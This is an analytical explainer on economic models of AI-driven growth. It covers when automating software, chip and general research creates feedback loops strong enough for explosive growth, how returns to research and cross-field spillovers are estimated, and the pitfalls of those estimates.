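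### One better chip, followed around every loop

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI does 20% of the tasks in every sector, labour's share is 0.6, and the returns to research are 1 in software, 2 in hardware and 0.3 in general research. Somebody then discovers a coating that makes every chip permanently 1% faster, on top of any improvements engineers would have found anyway. AI labour immediately rises by 1%.

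| Loop | What the extra 1% of AI labour does | Further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Output rises 0.2% and pays for 0.2% more computers | 0.2% |
| Software | Research effort rises 0.2%, and software ends up 0.2% better | 0.2% |
| Hardware | Research effort rises 0.2%, and chips end up 0.4% better | 0.4% |
| General research | Effort rises 0.2%, technology ends up 0.06% better, output rises 0.1% and pays for 0.1% more computers | 0.1% |
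| Total | | 0.9% |

The second round is nine tenths of the first, the third is nine tenths of the second, and so on. (In practice the rounds overlap, because software and chip engineers work at the same time.) AI labour eventually rises by about 10%, because chips are 5% better, software is 2% better and there are 3% more computers. The initial 1% improvement has grown tenfold, but growth doesn't explode, because each round is smaller than the last. If AI did 25% of the tasks instead of 20%, the first round would be 1.125% and each later round would be larger than the one before.

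The goods loop has no r because accumulating computers already behaves like a research field with returns of exactly 1. If output permanently doubles and people invest the same share of it, the stock of computers eventually doubles too.

The effect of general research is divided by labour's share because better technology also leads to more ordinary capital. Better technology initially raises output by 0.06%. The extra output pays for more machinery, which has an exponent of 0.4 and raises output by a further 0.4 × 0.06%, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … is 1/0.6, so output ends up 0.1% higher. In the goods loop, the same multiplier cancels labour's exponent of 0.6. AI labour initially raises output by 0.6 × 0.2% = 0.12%, and the extra machinery brings the increase to 0.2%.

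### Why the terms add

When knowledge spills over in both directions between two fields of human research, a gain has to pass through both fields before it comes back, so the strengths of the two spillovers multiply. In the automated economy, every loop passes through AI labour and can return to it without the others, so the strengths of the loops add. For example, better chips run more AI chip designers, who design better chips, even if nobody has automated anything else.

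No sector therefore has to be strong enough to cross the threshold by itself. In the example, the largest term is 0.4, and at 25% automation it is only 0.5, but the total is above the threshold. Automation can also be very uneven. If AI does all of the software research and nothing else, the condition reduces to rS greater than 1, which is Ord's case. If AI does all the work of producing goods and none of the research, G is exactly 1, so also automating a little research would push it over the threshold.

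The size of each sector doesn't appear in the condition. Automating a sector adds more to G if its ideas run out more slowly. Chip research employs a tiny fraction of the workforce, but with rH at 2, as in the example, one more percentage point of automation there adds 0.02 to G, compared with 0.01 for the same increase in automation across all goods production.

Growth also rises steeply as automation nears the threshold. In the example, if the population and every research staff grow by 1% a year, steady output growth is 1.5% with no automation, about 2.5% when AI does 10% of the tasks, and 12% when it does 20%. The threshold is at about 22% of tasks. Because most of the effect comes late, a small measured effect of AI on growth would be weak evidence of how close an economy was to the threshold.

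### Where direct knowledge spillovers would enter

In the baseline, Davidson and colleagues set every φ to zero, so discoveries in one field don't make researchers in another more productive. One sector affects another only through AI labour or investment, which is why the condition contains no spillover parameters. Without automation, G is zero whatever the returns to research.

The general version of the network has both. If knowledge in one field rises by 1%, the flow of ideas in another rises by

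φ + f · λ · σ

Here φ is the direct knowledge spillover. The second part is the AI-mediated spillover, in which σ is the percentage by which AI labour rises when the first field advances by 1%, f is the share of research tasks that AI performs in the second field, and λ is the second field's parallelization penalty. σ is 1 for software and hardware, and 0 for general research, which adds to AI labour only by raising output.

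For example, if f = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 for the effect of software on chip research, a 1% improvement in software supplies 1% more AI labour, which raises research effort in chips by 0.2% and the flow of new chip ideas by 0.1%. If the software also makes the human engineers more productive, with φ = 0.1, the flow of new chip ideas rises by 0.2% in total.

Direct spillovers make the loops stronger. In the chip example, suppose that each 1% of progress in hardware eventually adds 0.2% to software through φ alone, and that software does the same for hardware. Gains then pass back and forth between the two, which multiplies both research terms by 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25. Their sum rises from 0.6 to 0.75, which raises G from 0.9 to 1.05, so the same 20% of automation that left growth steady now makes it explode.

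Whether that makes the baseline cautious depends on how r was estimated. If r is calculated by dividing a field's past progress by the growth of its research effort, it includes gains that came from other fields as well as from the field's own research. In this example, if both research staffs had grown at the same rate in the past, the estimates would be about 1.46 for software and 2.29 for hardware, instead of 1 and 2. Multiplied by 0.2, these sum to 0.75, so they already include the direct spillovers in full, and adding φ would count them twice.

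The estimates are misleading when automation is uneven. Suppose AI does all the software research and people do everything else. The software estimate of G is 1.46, but the correct figure is 1.25. The estimate is too high because part of software's past progress came from chip engineers, whose numbers were also growing, and automating software research doesn't add chip engineers. A software-only explosion is therefore the scenario most prone to this error.

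### Capability instead of a headcount

Cunningham and colleagues connect AI research to the economy in a similar way, but with AI capability at the centre where Davidson and colleagues have AI labour. Algorithms, training and data determine how capable AI is. Capability then feeds back in three ways, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the three strengths add up to more than 1:

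a·u/β + y·m + a·y·k/β > 1

Each letter other than β is the percentage response to a 1% change:

- a is the response of capability to better algorithms
- u is the response of the flow of new algorithms to capability
- y is the response of output to capability
- m is the response of capability to more training compute and data together
- k is the response of the flow of new algorithms to more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers

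β is the usual measure of how fast new algorithms become harder to find. The first term is the core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the second, capability raises output, and the extra output pays for training compute and data, which raise capability again. This loop would keep turning even if nobody improved an algorithm. The third runs from algorithms through capability and output to the compute that algorithm researchers use.

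For illustration, let a = 1, u = 0.3, β = 0.5, y = 0.3, m = 1 and k = 0.3. The core loop then has a strength of 0.6, and the other two have strengths of 0.3 and 0.18. Together they add up to 1.08, so progress accelerates, even though no single loop is strong enough to cause this alone. If capability had no effect on output, only the core loop's 0.6 would remain and progress would slow down.

In these equations, Cunningham and colleagues treat compute as something money buys and leave a separate field of hardware research for future work. Unlike the model of Davidson and colleagues, theirs therefore can't show chip designers and programmers speeding each other up. Cunningham and colleagues do, however, separate the compute that trains an AI system from the compute that researchers use for experiments, and they let the elasticities change over time.

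Output here can mean either a country's GDP or the revenue of one AI company. A company whose better model brings in 10% more revenue can buy about 10% more chips, provided its purchases don't push up the price. The economic loops can therefore operate inside a company long before AI visibly affects national income. They would weaken if every AI company tried to buy more chips at once and chip factories couldn't keep up, because some of the extra money would go into higher prices.

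### How acceleration could stay inside AI research

In the model so far, the same AI finds better algorithms and makes the economy more productive. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capability, which is skill at improving AI, from broad capability, which is usefulness in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms may raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into algorithm research, so algorithmic progress can accelerate without broad capability accelerating.

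Acceleration can stay inside AI research only if the connection between algorithms and broad capability keeps getting weaker as algorithms improve. A weak but constant connection isn't enough. If each 1% improvement in algorithms always adds 0.1% to broad capability, then broad capability grows at a tenth of the rate of algorithms, and it accelerates when they do.

The condition for broad capability to accelerate therefore has an extra term:

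E + s > 1

E is the total strength of the loops in algorithm research. It equals 1−β plus the response that runs through narrow capability. The term s, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in the connection between algorithms and broad capability when algorithms improve by 1%. If E is 1.2 and s is −0.5, the sum is 0.7, and growth is explosive inside the laboratory while progress outside it slows. By the time algorithms have improved 32-fold, their growth rate has doubled, but the connection has fallen to 18% of its original strength, so broad capability is growing at about a third of its initial rate.

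Cunningham and colleagues suggest that limited data might weaken the connection. Improving an algorithm is a task with a clear score, and computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems. Work without such a score may depend on data that is scarce or slow to collect. They think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term. They expect this acceleration to extend beyond AI research to other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and software development, so narrow and broad capability would be less distinct than in the equations. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, similarly think that AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general.

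Confining acceleration to AI research also makes it harder to sustain. If narrow capability doesn't raise output, it brings in no money for compute, and the core loop has to exceed 1 by itself. In the three-loop example, it was only 0.6. Revenue from selling the narrow skill could make up some of the difference, since companies pay for programming.

Narrow progress may also lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is optimized only for benchmark scores but discovers a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. That would loosen the data constraint that had limited broad capability.

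The model of Davidson and colleagues can represent part of this distinction through its automation shares. If AI does most software research and almost nothing in the rest of the economy, fS is high while fY and fA are close to zero. But in this model, better software always supplies more AI labour of the same kind to every sector. A 1% improvement raises the effective numbers of AI drug researchers and AI programmers by 1% each. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the improvement can stop helping drug research while still helping programming.

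Acceleration could even be confined to one part of AI research. Suppose that half the computing cost of an AI system comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total by 49.5%. No improvement to that process can cut the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It can look self-sustaining, but it ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

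### Fast loops and slow loops

Neither explosion condition includes delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI progress into three loops that differ mainly in how long each cycle takes.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Room for improvement (very rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new system | 10¹²-fold |
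| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which design chips, make them and supply the machinery | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The first two loops correspond to the software and hardware terms of the explosion condition. The third, chip production, corresponds to part of the goods term. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, higher output pays for more computers, whoever makes them. In the third loop, robots make the computers, and the additional robots and chips are used to build more of both. If robots can do all the work and raw materials don't run short, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so this loop has returns of about 1 before counting any improvement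 in the robots.

In its companion note, Forethought adds up the returns of the three loops and checks whether the total is above 1. This is the explosion condition when AI does all the work, because each automation share is then 1 and drops out. During the transition the shares matter, and Forethought expects them to rise in the order shown in the table. AI companies can collect all the data they need about software research from their own staff, whereas much knowledge about making chips passes from master to apprentice in other companies and takes physical experiments to test. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

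Three kinds of intelligence explosion follow from this order. In a software explosion, the software loop is strong enough by itself to accelerate progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that progress would accelerate with software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

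These numbers are judgements, but they suggest that Forethought doesn't see the loops as independent. It gives the chip technology loop a 65% chance of being strong enough by itself. If that were independent of the software loop, the chance that at least one of them was strong enough would be about 83%, but Forethought gives only 75% for the two together. The lower figure fits its remark that the loops tend to be weak for the same reasons. For example, both chip loops are weaker if more computing power doesn't make AI more intelligent.

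Delays matter most when a fast loop can't sustain growth without a slow one. Suppose that an extra 1% of AI labour produces another 0.6% through software after three months, and another 0.6% through chip production after three years. The total is 1.2%, more than the original 1%, so the gain keeps growing, but it takes almost six years to double. If the whole 1.2% came through software, the gain would double in less than a year. The software delay is three months in both cases, but in the first, the gains from software alone would die out within a few rounds, so sustained growth has to wait for new factories.

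For the same value of G, an explosion that depends on hardware starts much more slowly than one that software can sustain alone. Companies can use an improved AI system in research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues focus on software for this reason. They also note that a training run can take three months or more, so the software loop has a delay too, and adding researchers doesn't necessarily remove it.

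The delays can also change. Some chip designs can go straight into existing factories, whereas ASML has to build and install new machines before anyone can use its improvements. AI might also find faster ways to train systems or build factories. In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in both chip loops before software reaches its limits. In another, software improves about a thousand-fold, then progress slows until the chip loops speed it up again. In a third, software and chip technology together are too weak to speed up AI progress, which continues at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until automated factories have had years to multiply.

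## Estimates of the returns to research in each sector

Checking the explosion condition requires an estimate of r, the returns to research, for every field in which AI might do that work. Economists can't run an experiment that doubles the number of chip engineers in the world, so they infer r from historical data. They usually divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort that went into improving it.

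### Dividing progress by effort

The method works because, in the standard equation, a technology that progresses steadily grows r times as fast as its research effort. The method doesn't require separate values of λ and β, which are much harder to estimate.

The ratio is lower than r while the technology's growth rate is still rising, because progress hasn't caught up with the effort, and higher than r while the growth rate is falling. After a change in the growth of effort, the gap between the ratio and r shrinks at a rate of about λ times the growth rate of effort. With λ = 1 and chip research growing by 7.4% a year, half the gap closes in about nine years. AI research effort has grown much faster. If it triples every year, its continuous growth rate is 110% (the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10), and half the gap closes in less than eight months. A few years of data may therefore be enough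 to estimate r for AI software, while chips need decades of data.

Fast-growing research effort still biases estimates of r if it grows in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. An estimate of r covering this period will be too high if it omits the new input, and too low if it counts the input before it has produced results.

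### Chips and the whole economy

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research effort by dividing research and development spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law to measure progress in chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort in the semiconductor industry grew 18-fold, or just under 7% a year. Dividing the growth rate of transistors by the growth rate of research effort gives an r of about 5.

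For the whole American economy, they used total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort grew 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while productivity grew at well under half that rate and slowed somewhat. Allowing for the slowdown, r is about 0.32. (Bloom and colleagues report β with λ set to 1, which is the inverse of r: 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy.)

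Chips have a high r even though they are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Keeping up the same pace of progress took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. But the number of transistors on a chip grew about three million-fold over that period, so each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by only about 14%.

The estimate for chips affects the explosion condition more than any other. If r is 5 for hardware, 1 for software and 0.32 for general research, and labour's share is 0.6, the threshold is about 13% of tasks, assuming the same share is automated in every sector. The hardware term accounts for two thirds of the total. If r for hardware were 2.5, the threshold would be 20%.

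### Software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares statistical methods for estimating r and applies them to several kinds of software, including chess engines. Programmers can measure progress in chess engines precisely by having a new version play the old one. The estimates for software cluster loosely around 1, the value at which fully automated software research would neither accelerate nor slow down.

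Later estimates for AI research tend to be higher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* used evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured research effort by the number of human researchers. It concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates r for three subfields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. It measures effort by the number of different authors who published papers in each subfield. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues, who build on these figures, give 90% credible intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the data are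 compatible with an r well below 1. All three estimates use the same model and the same kind of author count, so a flaw in either would affect them all, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of the three, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to work out how quickly progress would speed up if AI did all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, so progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

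That result depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.43, r would be the same, but the tenfold speedup would take about three years. The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because duplicated work should push λ below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by 2.6. The estimate may be high because something else, such as computing power, was growing along with the number of authors.

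Cunningham and colleagues include computing power in their estimate and get an r of about 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning training a system to a given capability takes a third as much computing as it did a year earlier. They assume that research effort also triples, based on yearly growth of two- to threefold in company staff and 3.3-fold in the world's stock of AI chips.

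The efficiency gains in the table come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues collect, and dividing the logarithms gives the values of r. Other published growth rates would give very different values. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
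|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small systems) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest systems) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Values above 1 are more common in the table, but whether the correct value is above or below 1 depends on choices that the data don't determine. Companies have published little about the computing power used to train systems since 2024, so estimates of the most recent efficiency gains are the least certain.

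### Who counts as a researcher

Author counts depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. A count for language models that leaves out people who work on optimization or chip-level programming misses some of the effort behind the field's progress. A count that includes everybody who publishes about language models includes many people who contribute nothing to that progress. Chan and colleagues point out that such errors bias the estimate only if the number of people wrongly included or left out grows at a different rate from the number correctly counted.

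An alternative measure of research effort, the number of staff at AI companies, leaves out university research, which the companies use freely. If university research grew more slowly than company staff, total effort also grew more slowly than company staff, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

Headcounts also don't account for differences in researchers' ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2025), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so average ability falls as the profession expands. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year while their average ability falls by 1% a year, effective effort grows by only 3%, and an estimate of r based on the headcount has to be raised by a third. Falling average ability would then explain part of the apparent increase in how hard ideas are to find.

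This matters for AI because copies of a system all have the same ability, so doubling their number doesn't require hiring people less suited to the work. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the corrected, higher r applies to automated research. Dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, reduces the problem to the extent that pay reflects research ability. Author counts don't correct for ability, and a field as fashionable as AI is likely to attract many newcomers.

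### Computing power as a missing input

Leaving out computing power probably biases the estimates in the opposite direction. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used the rest. Dividing software progress by the growth in headcount alone attributes to researchers the progress that additional computers made possible.

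Cunningham and colleagues propose weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending, because a company that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to how much a 1% increase in it adds to total research effort. If companies choose badly, the shares still reflect how much they believe each input contributes.

Suppose salaries are a third of spending and computing is two thirds, and that each year staff doubles and computing grows 3.3-fold. In continuous rates, staff grows by 69% a year and computing by 119%, so total effort grows by about 103%. If software efficiency triples each year, it grows by 110%.

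| Calculation | r |
|---|---|
| Software progress divided by growth in staff | 1.6 |
| Software progress divided by growth in total effort | 1.1 |
| Response to staff alone, with computing held fixed | 0.4 |

The last figure is a third of the one above it, because a 1% increase in staff adds only a third of a percent to total effort. A software explosion with a fixed stock of computers depends on this figure. Dividing by headcount instead gives a number more than four times as large. The shares are only illustrative. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, but nobody outside the companies knows how all their research spending is split, and there are no public data on how much they spend running AI to do research. The split could also change once AI does more of the work.

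This difference also makes it hard to compare chips with software. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by total spending, which, as Chan and colleagues note, covers equipment as well as people. Their r of 5 therefore applies when all of a chip laboratory's inputs grow together. It would be lower if the laboratory added engineers but no test equipment.

A laboratory could answer the question directly by randomly giving some teams extra staff and others extra computing. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress, because the existing debate rests on weaker data than most people realize. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

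### The unit of progress

The value of r depends on the unit used to measure a technology. Halving the width of each transistor quadruples the number that fit on a chip of a given size. If Bloom and colleagues had measured progress by width instead of transistor count, the growth rate would have been half as high and r would have been about 2.5. Both units are valid, but the explosion condition requires one in which a 1% improvement supplies 1% more AI labour.

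For hardware, the relevant measure is useful computation per dollar. Transistor count is a rough substitute because it leaves out changes in chip prices, and more transistors don't always produce proportionally more computation. If computation per dollar had grown by 20% a year with the same research effort, r would be about 3. But a chip designed for AI can perform better with simpler arithmetic or faster memory, without having more transistors.

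For software, the right measure is how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing while it runs. Existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency instead, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the two are. They cite a finding that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. Part of this comes from better hardware, but even a 9-fold fall is much faster than a threefold gain in training efficiency. Estimates based on training may therefore miss a lot of progress. They also tend to leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of software tools.

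Researchers measure efficiency gains in training indirectly, usually as the improvement in capability that growth in computing power doesn't explain. But some algorithms help only on large systems. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance a great deal when training uses a lot of computing power, but rather little otherwise.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. When both grow tenfold, capability grows a hundredfold, and the usual calculation attributes a tenfold gain to algorithms. But if computing power had stayed at 100, the better algorithms would not have raised capability at all. An r estimated from this growth would therefore be far too high for a software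 explosion with a fixed stock of computers.

The real effect is weaker than this, and it might partly be a result of the growth in computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large systems because their own systems kept getting larger. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed size, as university laboratories with few computers already do. Historical data cannot show how many such improvements exist.

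### From human researchers to AI

Even a perfect estimate of r for human researchers would apply to AI only if machines used up ideas in the same way as people. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation depends on this assumption. It combines people, AI systems and computers into a single measure of effort, and assumes that they all draw on existing knowledge in the same way.

One experiment counts against it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, which programmers already compete to do. METR estimated from interviews with the programmers that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but gained almost nothing more once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to apple picking, with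 the agents quickly collecting the apples within reach and then finding very few more.

If that pattern is general, spending more on AI researchers of a given ability raises the flow of ideas much less than hiring more people does. But the evidence comes from one agent on one task, and a more capable system might find ideas that this agent could not. The evidence also covers only the effect of buying more of the same AI, whereas the feedback loop would improve the AI too.

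Greater ability among researchers could also raise the returns to research. Chan and colleagues suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, making AI systems a given percentage better at research is worth more than increasing their number by the same percentage.

Another difficulty is how fast the research workforce could grow. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow by that much. Economists have mostly tested the standard equation on growth of a few percent a year, which leaves plenty of time for projects to build on each other's results. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, so a workforce that grows 100-fold in a year will probably benefit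 less from its size than one that takes a lifetime to grow as much. This suggests that λ falls as growth speeds up, but no historical series is long enough, or includes fast enough growth, to estimate by how much.

### Spillovers inside the measured returns

As in the chip example earlier, returns measured with the ratio method already include gains from other fields. For a field that receives spillovers from one other field,

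measured r = own r + (φ/β) × (growth of the other technology ÷ growth of own research effort)

The own r is the returns to research the field would have if the other technology did not improve. The second term can be large when the other technology grows quickly or the field's own research effort grows slowly, and both are true for chips.

This example is an original calculation with hypothetical spillovers, not a published estimate. Software improves by 110% a year and its research effort also grows by 110%, so measured r is 1. Chips improve by 37% a year and their research effort grows by 7.4%, so measured r is 5. The assumed value of φ/β is 0.3 for the spillover from chips to software and 0.1 for the spillover from software to chips.

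- In software, chips contribute 0.3 × 37/110, or about 0.1, so the own return is 0.9.
- In chips, software contributes 0.1 × 110/7.4, or about 1.5, so the own return is 3.5.

The weaker of the two spillovers makes by far the larger difference, because chip research effort has grown so slowly compared with software.

Suppose next that AI does the same share f of research in both fields and no other work. Without spillovers, growth explodes if f × (1 + 5) is greater than 1, so the threshold is 16.7%. With spillovers, each 1% of progress that software researchers make adds 0.1% to chips, and each 1% that chip researchers make adds 0.3% to software. Gains also go back and forth between the fields, which divides the total by 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97. The condition becomes

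f × (1.1 × software's own r + 1.3 × chips' own r) / 0.97 > 1

With the corrected returns of 0.9 and 3.5, the threshold is 17.5%, slightly higher than it would be without spillovers. Using the measured returns of 1 and 5 would count spillovers twice and give a threshold of 12.8%, which would wrongly suggest that spillovers make an explosion considerably easier.

| Spillovers | Own returns (software, chips) | Threshold with measured returns | Threshold with own returns |
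|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Chips to software only | 0.9, 5 | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| Software to chips only | 1, 3.5 | 16.4% | 21.7% |
| Both | 0.9, 3.5 | 12.8% | 17.5% |

The threshold can rise because automation would change how fast research effort grows in one field relative to the other. In the past, software research effort grew about 15 times as fast as chip research effort, so chip research got a lot of help from software for every engineer it added. If AI expands research in both fields at the same rate, that advantage disappears. In this example, the full return to chips, including spillovers, falls from 5 to 3.7, while the full return to software rises by slightly less, from 1 to 2.

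Spillovers therefore lower the threshold if each sector's own returns to research are held fixed, but not necessarily if those returns are estimated from historical data. If software has been helping chip design, chip engineers achieved less by themselves than the record suggests. Correcting for this lowers the estimate of their own returns, which raises the threshold. The net effect depends mostly on the direction of the spillover. After the correction, spillovers from chips to software still lower the threshold by almost as much, whereas spillovers from software to chips raise it.

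The data also limit how strong the spillover from software into chips can be. If φ/β were about 0.34, software alone would account for all the measured progress in chips. The example uses a φ/β of 0.1, which corresponds to a φ of only about 0.03 if λ is 1, so doubling the level of software would raise the flow of chip ideas by 2%. A statistical study could easily miss an effect of that size, even though it accounts for 30% of the measured return to chip research.

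## Estimates of spillovers from company and public research

Economists have measured spillovers for decades, mostly between organizations rather than between fields. They estimate how much one company's research, or government-funded research, raises the productivity or inventions of others. Many of the estimates are large, but Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports little consensus on the size of the benefits or on how to measure spillovers. The explosion condition depends more narrowly on how much software knowledge helps chip research and how much chip knowledge helps software research.

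### How competition hides spillovers

When one company does more research, other companies may learn from it, but they may also lose customers to its better products, which economists call business stealing. Suppose a phone maker's research teaches a rival enough to raise its value by 3%, while the phone maker's improved phones take away customers worth 3% of the rival's value. An economist who compares the phone maker's research spending with the rival's value will find no effect, even though knowledge spilled over.

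Business stealing also raises the phone maker's return on research. When customers switch brands, the phone maker gains what its rival loses, so society gains nothing from the switch itself. If this effect were strong enough, companies would do too much research, and the usual case for subsidizing it would be wrong.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, distinguished technology spillovers from the effects of competition by separately measuring how close American companies are to each other in technology and in the products they sell. A company should benefit from research by companies with similar technology but different products, and be harmed by research by companies that sell the same products but use different technology.

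Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data through 2015. To measure closeness in technology, they work out what share of each company's patents falls into each of 426 classes at the US patent office. The closeness of companies i and j is then

(sum of T_i · T_j) / √(sum of T_i² × sum of T_j²)

where T_i is company i's share in a class and each sum runs over all the classes. Two companies with the same mix of patents have a closeness of 1, and two with no class in common have a closeness of 0.

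Suppose a chip company has 80% of its patents in semiconductors and 20% in computer processing, and a software company has the reverse split. Their closeness is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. If the software company has a research stock of $10 billion, built up from past spending, it adds $4.7 billion to the pool of outside research that the chip company can learn from. A drug company with no patents in either class adds nothing to that pool.

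The measure for products works the same way, but uses shares of sales in 473 industries instead of shares of patents. Each company has two pools, one of research it might learn from and one of research that might help competitors take its customers. The two effects could not be separated if every company's technological neighbours were also its competitors, but in the updated data the correlation between the two pools (in logarithms) is about 0.43.

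### Tax credits and common shocks

Even with two pools, other influences can look like spillovers. If demand for AI jumps, many chip companies will earn more per worker and spend more on research. A simple comparison would then suggest that each company's research made the others more productive, even if none had learned from the others.

Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. With a corporate tax rate of 30%, for example, a 10% research credit cuts the effective cost of research by about 14%, because a $10 credit on $100 of research is worth as much to the company as $14.30 of pre-tax income. State credits differ and change over time, and companies have laboratories in different states, which can be identified from the inventors' addresses on patents.

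Suppose California raises its research tax credit and companies with laboratories there do more research. A Texas company with similar technology then has more research to learn from, for a reason unrelated to demand for its own products. If its productivity rises relative to that of similar companies with fewer technological neighbours in California, the extra research is a plausible cause. In practice, the economists calculate the research costs of each company's neighbours, weighted by technological closeness, and use them to isolate the part of the neighbours' research that tax policy explains.

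With this method, Bloom and colleagues found that knowledge spillovers outweighed business stealing. The gross social return to research, which counts the gains to all companies, was at least twice the private return to the company that paid for it.

Lucking and colleagues extended the sample from 705 companies to 1,985 and estimated a marginal social return of 58% and a marginal private return of 14%. An extra $100 of research stock therefore raises output across the economy by about $58 a year, while the company that paid for it earns about $14. Spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, though they rose temporarily during the digital technology boom of 1995 to 2004.

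*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, an earlier version of the same work, reports that the ratio of social to private returns rose from 3 to 4. This needn't mean spillovers became stronger, because the ratio also rises when private returns fall. For example, if a company's research always brings others $44 and the company's own return falls from $22 to $14, the ratio rises from 3 to just over 4. The ratio is useful for deciding how much to subsidize research but is a poor measure of how strongly knowledge spreads.

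### Weak points of patent-based distance

Tax credits don't remove every common shock. A state trying to attract an industry might introduce a credit and also spend more on its universities. Companies with similar technology often have laboratories in the same places, so they would all benefit from that spending.

Lychagin, Pinkse and colleagues (2014), in *Spillovers in Space*, estimated the effects of closeness in geography, technology and product markets at the same time. They found that geography matters, and may matter more than the other two. The location of a company's researchers mattered more than the location of its headquarters, as one would expect if people learn from others nearby. A study that leaves out geography may therefore attribute spillovers to similar technology when they came from physical closeness.

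A more serious limitation for spillovers between sectors is that the formula for closeness assumes research spills over fully within a patent class and not at all between classes. The chip company and the software company in the example have a closeness of 0.47 only because each has patents in both classes. If the chip company had patents only in semiconductors and the software company only in computer processing, their closeness would be 0, however much each learned from the other. The standard measure therefore excludes by assumption the kind of effect that φ describes.

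Bloom and colleagues also developed a version that allows spillovers between classes. It treats two technologies as close if the same companies often patent in both, as with computer processing and computer input and output. This is more realistic, but a company may patent in both because its customers want a product that uses both, not because knowledge of one helps researchers in the other.

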